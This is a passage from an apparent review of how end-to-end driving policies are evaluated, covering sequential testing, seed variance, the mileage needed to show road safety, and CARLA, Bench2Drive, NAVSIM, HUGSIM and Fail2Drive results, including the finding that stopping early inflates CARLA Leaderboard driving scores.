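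Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the approach to scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task that a robot completes. Their method, N-SCORE, works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a capital of X₀ = 1 and updates it after the nth pair of trials:

Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ · (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)).

Here r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's score, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the tester sets using only the earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the capital doesn't grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A tester who claims an improvement only once the capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of making a false claim, however often they check.

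With a constant stake of 0.5, each route in the Navigation results that only Huang and colleagues' policy completes multiplies the capital by 1.5. Four such routes bring it to about 5, well short of the 20 needed, while eight would be enough. If CILRS fails on 8% of routes and the other policy on none, getting eight such routes would require about 100 episodes of each policy on average.

On data from robot experiments, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than conventional fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure. The second reduction comes from the more detailed score. A robot that completes 90% of its task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero, but their partial scores differ clearly. For driving policies that complete every route, the share of the route completed is always 100%, so it is no more informative than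 the success rate. A useful score would have to reflect something that still varies, such as the distance from the expert's path, which Huang and colleagues also measured. Neither STEP nor N-SCORE can compensate for routes that are too similar, because both assume independent trials.

### One trained network or a method

The calculations so far apply to a single trained network, but the claims in a paper are usually about a method, which can produce a different network with each training seed.

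Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS twelve times with different seeds and compared the results on NoCrash. They report how much the success rate varied with random starting parameters and with a pretrained image network.

| NoCrash task | Random starting parameters | Pretrained image network |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 23% | 4% |
| Regular | 26% | 12% |
| Dense | 42% | 38% |

Pretraining greatly reduced the variation on empty roads but hardly reduced it in dense traffic. It is unclear what the percentages measure, because according to the text the success rate can change by up to 42%, while the table labels the figures as variances. The variance of a rate between 0 and 1 can't be as high as 0.42. If the unit is squared percentage points, the standard deviation in dense traffic is 6.5 points, a much smaller effect than a change of 42%.

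The seed also affected how the networks failed. In dense traffic in the new town and weather, Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in training seed. One used more throttle and often drove into other vehicles. The other completed more episodes and had fewer crashes, but it tended to stop without reason and ran out of time more often.

For their CoRL2017 comparison, Codevilla and colleagues reported the best of five seeds. This raises the expected score even if all five networks are equally good, because the best result is partly due to luck. Suppose each network has a true success rate of 96%. Each network then has a 13% chance of completing 50 episodes without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the five does so is 50%. A perfect score over 50 episodes supports a lower bound of 94.2% on the true success rate of a single network, but only 91.2% if the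 score is the best from five equally good networks.

Xiao and colleagues report five training runs for each type of network, which show how this can distort a comparison. They rated every network on 75 validation episodes.

| Input | Ratings of the five training runs | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 48, 36, 46, 40, 36 | 41 | 48 |
| Depth only | 74, 67, 73, 68, 68 | 70 | 74 |
| Camera and depth, combined midway through the network | 61, 71, 58, 74, 52 | 63 | 74 |

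The best networks of the last two types have the same rating, although depth alone was seven points better on average and varied much less. Someone who can do only one training run would do better to choose depth alone.

Choosing the best network is reasonable if that network will drive a car. Codevilla and colleagues recommend several training runs for this purpose. The tester then needs new episodes to measure the network's success rate, since results on the episodes used to choose it are biased in its favour. For a claim about the method, the average and spread over all seeds are more informative.

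### Hundreds of millions of miles

The same calculation gives far larger numbers for fatal accidents on real roads. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. They treat each mile as a trial. If R is the probability of driving a mile without a failure, then n miles without a failure demonstrate this reliability with confidence

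C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln R.

With C = 95%, this is the bound from the beginning of this section, with miles instead of episodes. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. According to Kalra and Paddock, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

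A run without deaths is the most favourable case. To estimate a fatality rate like the human one to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. By the same method, showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers would take roughly 5 billion miles if its true fatality rate were 20% below theirs.

When the report appeared, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. According to Fortune (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety. The rule of three confirms this for deaths, since 10 million miles without one would still allow a rate as high as 30 per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate.

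Testing for less serious events takes much less driving because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash would be enough to show that a system matches these rates. By comparison, 150 static CoRL2017 episodes in Town 2 cover about 20 miles.

A commentary on the website Driverless Future objects that the RAND report should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people and the number depends partly on things other than the driver. The objection is sound, since deaths in the same crash are not independent events, but it changes the result very little. At 50% confidence, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, the commentary's figure is 67 million miles, while Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 64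 million. The confidence level matters far more, because raising it from 50% to 95% multiplies the distance by more than four.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other ways to demonstrate safety alongside test driving, and that some uncertainty will remain even then. One way is to test difficult situations directly instead of waiting for them to occur. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes such a test for individual driving skills. For each scenario, the test uses recordings of human driving to define a realistic range of situations and to exclude those in which no driver could avoid a collision. The test cases are meant to cover this whole range, including rare situations. A vehicle that passes all n cases is certified for the skill at a confidence level that depends on n, and testers can calculate the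 smallest n for the level they want.

Such a test needs far fewer runs than road driving because it leaves out most of the uneventful miles. But testers can't estimate a crash rate from its result unless they know how often each situation occurs on the road. The certificate also covers only the scenarios they thought to include.

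## What do current driving benchmarks measure?

CoRL2017 and NoCrash mainly record whether the car reached its destination. The benchmarks that replaced them also score how it drove, and most include situations absent from the first two CARLA towns, such as roadworks or a vehicle cutting in. Some still use CARLA, while others use recordings of real roads, either to score a short planned path or to rebuild the scene so that a policy can drive through it. Scores depend heavily on the benchmark, and the same policy design has scored 95 out of 100 on one CARLA test and less than 3 on another.

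### The driving score

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition in which policies drive on secret test routes. Version 1.0 mostly tested basic skills, such as keeping to a lane, turning and stopping at red lights. Version 2.0 added 38 types of traffic scenario, in which the car has to drive fast, leave the middle of its lane or get past unexpected obstacles. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to try to solve version 2.0 by imitation learning.

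The competition's main measure is the driving score, which combines progress and infractions:

DS = (1/n) · Σᵢ Rᵢ · Πⱼ pᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of routes, Rᵢ is the percentage of route i that the car completed, and pᵢⱼ is the penalty factor for the jth infraction on that route. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.7 for running a red light.

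Suppose a car completes 90% of a route, hits another vehicle and runs a red light. Its score for the route is 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8. Without the collision the score would be 63, and without either infraction it would be 90.

Very different driving can produce the same average score. A policy scores 50 if it completes every route but hits one pedestrian on each, or if it drives faultlessly but stops halfway through every route. Running two red lights multiplies the score by 0.49, which lowers it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

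### Why long routes push scores towards zero

Penalties for infractions multiply, so a car that runs one red light per kilometre keeps 70% of its credit after one kilometre, 17% after five and 3% after ten. The validation routes of version 2.0, all in CARLA's Town 13, average 12.4 km and contain about 100 scenarios each.

Zimmerlin and colleagues showed that this makes it profitable to stop early. Let I be the share of the credit that remains after an average kilometre. After completing a fraction x of a route of L kilometres, the car has a score of about

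DS(x) = 100 · x · I^(xL).

The factor x grows steadily, but I^(xL) shrinks exponentially. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the score peaks after −1/ln I kilometres, however long the route is. For their policy, a version of TransFuser++, the researchers estimated I = 0.43, which puts the peak at 1.18 km. By the formula, the policy would score about 4.2 points on a 10.3 km route if it stopped at the peak and 0.02 if it drove to the end. On a route this long, stopping early raises the score even for a policy whose only fault is running one red light every 3.6 km.

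They tested this by making the car stop for good after about 1.5 km.

| TransFuser++ on the Town 13 routes | Route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without Town 13, drives on | 50.2% | 1.08 |
| Trained without Town 13, stops early | 10.9% | 3.73 |
| Trained with Town 13, drives on | 68.5% | 0.96 |
| Trained with Town 13, stops early | 11.5% | 5.10 |

Parking the car more than tripled the score in one case and raised it more than fivefold in the other. In the results Zimmerlin and colleagues list for the secret routes, the leading entry scored 6.9 points and completed 18% of the distance. They conclude that all good entries stopped early in some way.

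Their proposed revision, the normalised driving score, multiplies the share of the route completed by I, which depends on infractions per kilometre instead of their total number. A car with I = 0.43 would then get 43 points for a full route and fewer for stopping early. (In their own tests they made the penalties harsher, to keep the scores in a similar range to before.)

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) used this measure for its policy, TransFuser v6 (TFv6). With no training data from Town 13, TFv6 had a normalised score of 4.0 and an ordinary driving score of 2.65 on that town's routes. PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver with privileged information, had a normalised score of 58.5, so the routes are difficult but not impossible.

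### Bench2Drive and its short routes

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses shorter routes. Each of its 220 routes is about 150 m long and built around a single scenario, such as a car door opening or an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. The benchmark covers 44 types of scenario, with five routes for each in different towns and weather. Scores for each scenario therefore show which situations cause trouble, although one failure changes a scenario's success rate by 20 percentage points.

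In Bench2Drive, a route counts as a success only if the car reaches the goal in time without any infraction. This is much stricter than NoCrash, since running a red light is enough to fail. Bench2Drive also reports the driving score, but it reports speed separately, whereas the Leaderboard deducts points for driving more slowly than nearby traffic, as *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out.

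Zimmerlin and colleagues call Bench2Drive a "training" benchmark because it tests policies in towns they were trained in. Its official training data also cover all 44 scenario types, whereas Fail2Drive adds types that are not in that data.

A car at 50 km/h covers 150 m in about 11 seconds, so it has little time to drift or to create later problems for itself. Nguyen and colleagues compared results on Bench2Drive with those on Longest6 v2, which has 36 CARLA routes of about 2 km in six towns.

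| Policy | Bench2Drive, driving score | Bench2Drive, success | Longest6 v2, driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 83.5 | 67.3% | 23 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 67.2% | 22 |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 69.1% | 7 |
| TFv6 | 95.2 | 86.8% | 62 |
| PDM-Lite, privileged information | 97.0 | 92.3% | 73 |

HiP-AD does slightly better than SimLingo and TransFuser++ on the short routes but far worse on the long ones. Nguyen and colleagues note that HiP-AD's training data were optimised for Bench2Drive. Route length alone also has a large effect. At the same failure rate per metre as on the short routes, HiP-AD would complete fewer than 1% of 2 km routes without an infraction. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that the earlier methods in its comparison completed none of the Longest6 v2 routes successfully.

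### How LEAD raised the scores

Most CARLA policies imitate an automated driver with privileged information. That driver may brake for a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a parked van, and the policy is then trained on a braking command that nothing in the image explains. The automated driver also has access to the exact speed of every vehicle, so it can pass safely with margins that would be dangerous for a policy relying on cameras.

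Nguyen and colleagues removed some of these advantages. Their new expert, also called LEAD, ignores road users outside the learner's view, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when turning. The expert's own driving score was no higher than PDM-Lite's. But training TransFuser++ on the new expert's demonstrations, with the same amount of data as before, raised its driving score from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2 and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive.

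CARLA gives the policy a series of positions to head for, called target points, which can be 200 m apart. TransFuser++ used the next target point at a late stage of the network and tended to steer straight at it, even when an obstacle was in the way. Nguyen and colleagues also moved the target point to an earlier stage and added the previous and following points, which brought the scores to 42.1 and 89.3. More varied data, a larger image network and additional sensors accounted for the rest of the increase to 62 and 95.2.

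By late 2026, several policies scored close to the expert on Bench2Drive. *DRIFT* (Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving score of 97.0 and a success rate of 89.4% for a policy trained on LEAD data. The policy includes a small language model that describes what the car should do and why, and the planner uses this model's output in every second frame. The researchers chose this interval based on results from Bench2Drive itself, and they call the gain of 1.1 points over the same policy without the language model only indicative.

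Another policy, BridgeDrive, scored 96.3 and 89.25% in the same comparison. Over three runs of the benchmark, the outcome of a single route attempt changes the success rate by 0.15 points, about the size of DRIFT's lead. *CLEAR* also reports the highest Bench2Drive scores in its own table, so these results don't establish which policy is best.

The success rate can still improve, since the LEAD expert completes 96.6% of the routes. The driving score partly hides this gap because an infraction removes only some of the credit for a route. TFv6 failed 13.2% of the routes but lost only 4.8 points, so its failed routes still scored about 64 on average, which is roughly the score left after hitting one vehicle or running one red light.

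### When the test software steers

A Bench2Drive score also depends on the software around the policy. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) studied the default controller, which turns a planned path into steering. It calculates one steering angle towards the policy's path and another towards the next target point. If the target point's angle is smaller, or if the car has strayed too far, the controller steers towards the target point and ignores the path. In some scenarios, it ignored the path in more than half of the frames.

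The researchers switched off this substitution for two well-known policies, UniAD and VAD, on a subset of ten routes. They then also corrected the target points, which were about 5 m ahead of the car in the training data but typically 65 m away when UniAD was tested. For comparison, they ran a program that uses no sensors, drives at a constant 18 km/h and steers towards the target point.

| Driving score (success rate), ten routes | Default software | Policy does all the steering | Target points also corrected |
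|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 (30%) | 19.8 (0%) | 26.1 (10%) |
| VAD | 52.4 (30%) | 52.5 (30%) | 59.3 (30%) |
| No sensors, constant speed | 48.6 (20%) | – | – |

On ten routes, a difference of a few points could be due to chance. But UniAD's loss of 34 points is hard to explain that way, and suggests that much of its performance depended on the controller. Under the default software, the program without sensors scored within five points of both policies.

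This fault doesn't explain the highest scores. Of the eight systems that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested, only UniAD and VAD used the default controller. The team also repeated the full benchmark with TFv6 and got a driving score of 94.5, close to the published 95.2.

Bench2Drive's comfort measure gives higher scores to cars that spend more time standing still. It divides the drive into one-second segments and counts those without sharp braking, acceleration or turning. A stationary car passes every segment, while errors in the software make almost any movement look uncomfortable. Across the eight systems, the correlation between comfort and time spent standing still was 0.97. It fell to 0.06 when the researchers corrected the errors and scored comfort by distance instead of time.

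### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

In 2018, Codevilla, López and colleagues found only a weak link between a driving policy's errors on recorded data and its success in the CARLA simulator. Even so, researchers continued to rank policies by how far their planned paths were from the recorded ones, often using the nuScenes dataset.

Li and colleagues questioned this in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* ("ego status" means the car's own speed and motion). According to Jia and colleagues, Li's study showed that the car only has to continue straight ahead in about 75% of the nuScenes validation frames. A network can do well on such frames by extending the car's recent motion. AD-MLP, which has no sensor input, had errors similar to those of complex camera-based policies.

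Jia and colleagues measured both kinds of performance on Bench2Drive, whose data contain more turns. The first column of numbers shows the average distance between the planned path and the expert's over two seconds.

| Policy | Open-loop error | Driving score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD-Base | 0.73 m | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| UniAD-Tiny | 0.80 m | 40.7 | 13.2% |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 42.4 | 15.0% |
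| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 62.4 | 31.2% |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 64.2 | 33.1% |
| TCP, path version | 1.70 m | 59.9 | 30.0% |
| AD-MLP, no sensors | 3.64 m | 18.1 | 0% |

AD-MLP comes last on both measures, so a very large error is a useful warning. Among the policies with sensors, however, a smaller error doesn't mean better driving. The path version of TCP has more than twice the error of UniAD-Base but nearly twice its success rate. (The paper's text says that UniAD-Base drives worse than VAD, but its table shows the opposite. The claim is true of UniAD-Tiny.)

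The comparison isn't entirely fair, because TCP, ThinkTwice and DriveAdapter also learned from the expert's internal features, while UniAD and VAD did not. But the default controller helped UniAD so much that its driving score probably overstates its ability. Correcting for that would increase the mismatch between its small error and its poor driving.

### NAVSIM scores a four-second plan

NAVSIM also uses recordings, but it doesn't require the policy to copy the human driver. Its short simulation moves the car along the planned path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The first version calculates the score for each scene as

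PDMS = NC · DAC · (5 · TTC + 5 · EP + 2 · C) / 12.

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. A serious failure on either reduces the scene's score to zero. TTC measures whether the car leaves enough time to avoid a collision, EP measures progress along the route, and C measures comfort. The benchmark reports the average score over all scenes, out of 100.

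Unlike earlier open-loop tests, this method can give a sensible path a good score even if the human driver took a different one. But the policy plans only once, so the test doesn't show how it responds to the results of its own mistakes.

The second version, NAVSIM v2, approximates this in two stages. In the first, the policy plans from the real recording and gets a score that includes additional components, such as obeying traffic lights. In the second, it plans again from several nearby positions, using artificially rendered images. Results count more from positions closer to where the first plan ended, so a policy whose plan drifts to the left is tested more heavily on whether it can continue from further left.

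Scores are much lower on this version. On its difficult test set, navhard, the combined score is close to the product of the two stage scores, so scores of 82 and 69 give a total of 57.

### Benchmarks that rebuild real scenes

Closed-loop tests with realistic images need a scene that software can render from any position. Many use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded street as a cloud of small coloured blobs and renders new views from it. HUGSIM uses this method to rebuild scenes from four datasets of real drives, and the policy then drives through them. NeuroNCAP, published in 2024, also renders recorded streets and adds a vehicle on a collision course with the tested car.

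A reconstruction covers only what the recording car captured, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that this restricts these benchmarks to short drives. According to *Comfortably Stuck*, HUGSIM's main measure, the HD-Score, still rates the path the policy plans instead of the path the car drives.

*DriveZero* (2026), a report by the carmaker Xiaomi EV, lists results for several policies on NAVSIM and HUGSIM. The NAVSIM v1 figure for LTF, a version of TransFuser without lidar, comes from Nguyen and colleagues.

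| Policy | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2, navhard | HUGSIM, HD-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | – | 32.7 |
| LTF | 83.8 | 25.1 | 23.7 |
| GigaPixel | – | 50.1 | 38.5 |
| DrivoR-Scale | 94.6 | 54.6 | 38.1 |
| DriveZero | 94.8 | 51.5 | 39.4 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 95.3 | 57.1 | 46.6 |

The policies with the highest NAVSIM scores also do best on HUGSIM, so scoring a short plan appears to have some predictive value. However, it poorly predicts how large the differences between policies will be. UniAD and LTF have almost the same score on NAVSIM v1 but are nine points apart on HUGSIM, and the half-point gap between the two versions of DriveZero grows to seven points. If HUGSIM also rates planned paths, the agreement between the two benchmarks is weaker evidence about actual driving than it seems.

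Two driving policies also ranked differently on AlpaSim, a newer closed-loop simulator with real scenes, than on navhard. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested DRIFT on AlpaSim without its language model, it scored 89.5 and the larger policy Qwen-Drive scored 91.7. On navhard, DRIFT had been ahead by 32.5 to 30.5.

### What it means to pass the human reference

DriveZero was developed in two steps. The first network, DriveRL, learned by trial and error in simulated scenes built from real recordings. It received the exact positions of road users and lanes, so it didn't have to interpret images. The second network, DriveZero, then learned to plan similar paths from camera images alone. A version of it, DriveZero-Scale, trained on an additional 237,000 simulated scenes.

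DriveZero scored 94.8 on NAVSIM v1, the same as the recorded human drivers. DriveZero-Scale scored 95.3, and Xiaomi EV believes this model is the first end-to-end policy to exceed the human result.

| Component of the NAVSIM v1 score | Human drivers | DriveZero-Scale |
|---|---|---|
| No collision at fault | 100 | 99.2 |
| Stays on drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
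| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Total | 94.8 | 95.3 |

DriveZero-Scale outscores the human drivers only because it makes more progress in four seconds. Its five extra points for progress add about 2.1 to the total, while its lower scores on the three safety components subtract about 1.6. It collides or leaves the road slightly more often than the human drivers did. A collision score of 99.2 corresponds to roughly one collision in 125 scenes, or about one per eight minutes of planned driving. A car that kept revising its plan could avoid some of these collisions.

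Xiaomi EV shows scenes in which the human driver hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear, while the policy drives on. The policy may be driving better, or the driver may have had a reason to wait, such as a pedestrian who looked about to cross. The metric does not reward caution that turns out to be unnecessary.

The human reference is also a recording, so it can't respond to other road users. Its collision score is perfect because they repeat what they did around that drive. Some tests on nuPlan, the dataset from which NAVSIM takes its scenes, let other vehicles react to the car. In one of them, replaying the human's path scored 80.3, compared with 93.5 when the traffic was replayed too. A real driver would have adjusted to the changed traffic.

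The policy also has an advantage over the human drivers in Boston and Las Vegas because it is trained on the test's own measure, while they were not trying to maximise that score. DriveZero proposes 64 paths for each scene, and a separate part of the network, trained on the components of the NAVSIM score, picks the one with the highest predicted score. The comparison in *DRIFT* (Aghajanzadeh and colleagues) leaves out policies trained directly on the score, and its best result is 87.9.

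The margin is small. Nguyen and colleagues give the human result as 94.5 instead of 94.8, and DrivoR-Scale had already passed that lower figure with 94.6. DriveZero's score also did not depend heavily on replacing human demonstrations. In a smaller version of the system, training on human paths gave 93.9 and training on DriveRL's paths gave 93.6. The score rose to 94.4 only when DriveRL also supplied paths to alternative destinations.

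On HUGSIM, DriveZero-Scale completed 54.5% of each route on average, from 87.5% in easy scenes to 34.6% in hard ones. The developers call this a zero-shot result because they did no training specifically for HUGSIM. However, the image network had trained partly on pictures from Waymo's dataset, one of HUGSIM's four sources.

### The benchmarks side by side

The first table gives the highest scores reported in the papers discussed here. *CLEAR* claims further gains on both Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2.

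| Benchmark | High score by late 2026 | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Town 13 routes, normalised score | TFv6, 4.0 | PDM-Lite, 58.5 |
| Longest6 v2, driving score | TFv6, 62 | PDM-Lite, 73 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score and success | DRIFT, 97.0 and 89.4% | LEAD expert, 96.8 and 96.6% |
| NAVSIM v1 | DriveZero-Scale, 95.3 | Human drivers, 94.8 |
| NAVSIM v2, navhard | DriveZero-Scale, 57.1 | PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner with privileged information, 56.6 |
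| HUGSIM, HD-Score | DriveZero-Scale, 46.6 | – |

The second table compares how the tests work. "Held out" means absent from the training data under the usual rules.

| Benchmark | Loop | Scenes | Success rule or score | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 | Closed | Synthetic | Driving score; no pass mark | Secret routes in Town 14 |
| Town 13 routes | Closed | Synthetic | Driving score, ordinary or normalised | The whole town |
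| Longest6 v2 | Closed | Synthetic | Driving score | No town |
| Bench2Drive | Closed | Synthetic | Goal reached in time without any infraction; also driving score | No town and no scenario type |
| nuScenes planning | Open | Real | Distance from the recorded path; collisions | Other drives, often on the same streets |
| NAVSIM v1 | Open, with a four-second simulation of one plan | Real | Safety, progress and comfort; no pass mark | Other drives, often on the same streets |
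| NAVSIM v2 | Open, with new plans from nearby positions | Real, plus rendered views | Extended version of the v1 score | Recorded test scenes and rendered views |
| HUGSIM | Closed | Rebuilt from real recordings | Route completion and HD-Score | Depends on the policy's training data |

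## How far do scores fall when test conditions change?

A high Bench2Drive score shows that a policy can handle familiar kinds of situation, mostly in towns it has trained in. To measure how much worse it does when conditions change, testers need a second score from a test that differs only in the changed condition. Gerstenecker and colleagues built Fail2Drive to make this comparison. When they changed one feature of a situation, the success rates of seven learned policies fell by 22.8% on average. Some changes made almost no difference, while others caused every run to fail.

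### Pairs of routes that differ in one thing

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of routes in the residential, industrial and rural parts of CARLA's Town 13, with an average route length of 219 m. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation or ordinary driving, and the other adds or changes one thing at the same place.

The relative fall in the success rate S is

(S_familiar − S_changed) / S_familiar.

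SimLingo, a policy that combines one front camera with a language model, completed 79.3% of the familiar routes and 55.0% of the changed ones. That is a fall of 24.3 percentage points, or 30.6% of its original success rate.

The changes belong to 17 new classes of scenario in four categories.

| Category | Correct response | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar reason to brake | Slow down or stop | Animal instead of a pedestrian; partly covered stop sign; braking car without brake lights |
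| Unfamiliar obstacle | Steer around it | Car parked at an odd angle; roadworks without cones |
| New behaviour | Wait, follow slowly or brake while passing an obstacle | Fully blocked road; pedestrians walking in the lane |
| Irrelevant object | Drive on | Roadworks in the opposite lane; picture of a red light on a bus stop |

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran each policy with three test seeds. They also tested a version of PDM-Lite, the rule-based driver with privileged information, to check that a car could complete the routes.

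| Policy | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| ORION | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0, exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

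The seven learned policies' scores fall by an average of 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. A fall of more than about 13 points is unlikely to be chance, even if we leave out the repeated runs and treat the paired routes as separate samples. The four policies that did best on the familiar routes all fall by more than this. TCP, UniAD and ORION do not, although comparing the routes pair by pair could be more sensitive.

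TCP's driving score on the familiar routes is 24.7, which is lower than its success rate. This should be impossible if every successful route earns 100 points. If the paper has swapped TCP's two measures, the average fall in success rate is about 20% instead of 22.8%.

The expert's score stayed nearly constant, so the changed routes are solvable. But the researchers had extended the expert's rules to cover the new scenarios, so the result doesn't show that rule-based systems cope better with surprises. Like the expert, PlanT 2.0 receives exact object positions from the simulator, yet its score fell the most, so better perception alone would not have prevented the failures.

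### Large losses with blocked roads and new obstacles

For each category, Gerstenecker and colleagues report the harmonic mean of driving score (DS) and success rate (SR):

HM = 2 · DS · SR / (DS + SR).

The success rate is zero if no run succeeds, even if the car earns partial credit for distance. The table gives the four stronger policies' scores on the changed routes, with the relative change from the familiar routes in brackets.

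| Category | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to brake | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | −7.2% |
| Obstacle | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | −33.6% |
| New behaviour | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) | −53.6% |
| Irrelevant object | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) | −4.4% |

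The three weaker policies scored so low on some familiar routes that their relative changes mean little. UniAD's obstacle score, for example, rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13.

In the blocked-road scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales fill the whole road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. PlanT 2.0 was given the position of every object and still lost 69.5% of its score. TransFuser++ lost the least, 26.7%. In one of its failed runs, it correctly detected a vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed.

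A related scenario puts a wall across the road. In four of its five versions, the wall shows a full-size picture of a road. The scores of all four policies fell from around 100 to zero. SimLingo planned its path along the road in the picture and identified a vehicle there. TransFuser++ didn't react to the wall either, although its lidar measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it.

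In another scenario, a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane in front of the car. The policies often drove too close and hit the pedestrians when the group paused. SimLingo collided in 87% of its runs, and its score fell from 98.5 to 19.7. Its language output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

The familiar route in each of these pairs has no special situation, so the comparison is between ordinary driving and a task absent from the training data. The 53.6% fall therefore partly reflects the new task's difficulty. The obstacle pairs better isolate the effect of a changed appearance, because the car has to steer around something on both routes.

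The four policies still did poorly when the researchers placed new objects in the lane, scoring between 11 and 23. The objects were large and clearly visible to the camera. They also appeared in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but its network did not detect them. Many came from the same source as CARLA's standard objects, so the researchers doubt that unusual textures explain the failures.

At construction sites, different policies relied on different cues. Removing the large warning sign lowered TransFuser++'s score from 33.2 to zero, but SimLingo's only from 75.7 to 56.1. PlanT 2.0 depended on the cones instead, and its score fell from 100 to zero without them. These figures come from very few routes, since 100 pairs divided among 17 classes leave about six per class.

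### What the policies could still do

Three of the four stronger policies obeyed partly covered stop signs as reliably as normal ones. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios, mainly with snow and stickers on the sign. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as an infraction.

The policies also braked for some animals. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ responded correctly more often to deer and zebras, whose long legs look somewhat human, than to pigs and crocodiles. They often ignored or misclassified these animals, which are lower to the ground. In another test, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions when an ordinary car took their right of way than when an emergency vehicle did, probably because only emergency vehicles do this in standard CARLA scenarios.

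Irrelevant objects caused the smallest losses. TransFuser++ lost 2.2% of its score and HiP-AD improved slightly. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower, and PlanT 2.0 swerved to avoid a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way. Good results in this category are weak evidence of safe driving, because a policy that ignores unfamiliar objects will do well here but will also drive into those that block the road.

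### Newer policies score higher but still lose ground

Fail2Drive has a public leaderboard and a toolbox for creating new scenarios, according to Gerstenecker and colleagues. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several policies that were not in the original comparison. BLUE adds to SimLingo a small network that decides in each frame whether to generate a description before driving.

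| Policy | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 13.0 |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 14.6 |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 25.0 |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 22.6 |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 20.0 |

BridgeDrive succeeds on 75% of the changed routes, 14 points above the best learned policy in the original study. But its failure rate rises fivefold, from 5% to 25%, while SimLingo's roughly doubles, from 21% to 45%. The relative fall in success rate doesn't show this, because it is smaller for BridgeDrive.

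TFv6 improved on its predecessor, TransFuser++, by 14.8 points on the familiar routes and 9.6 on the changed ones, so about two thirds of the improvement carried over. A higher Bench2Drive score doesn't guarantee better results on changed routes. BLUE has a driving score of 90.6 on Bench2Drive, compared with 84.2 for TransFuser++, but it completed slightly fewer of the changed Fail2Drive routes.

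### Shortcut learning

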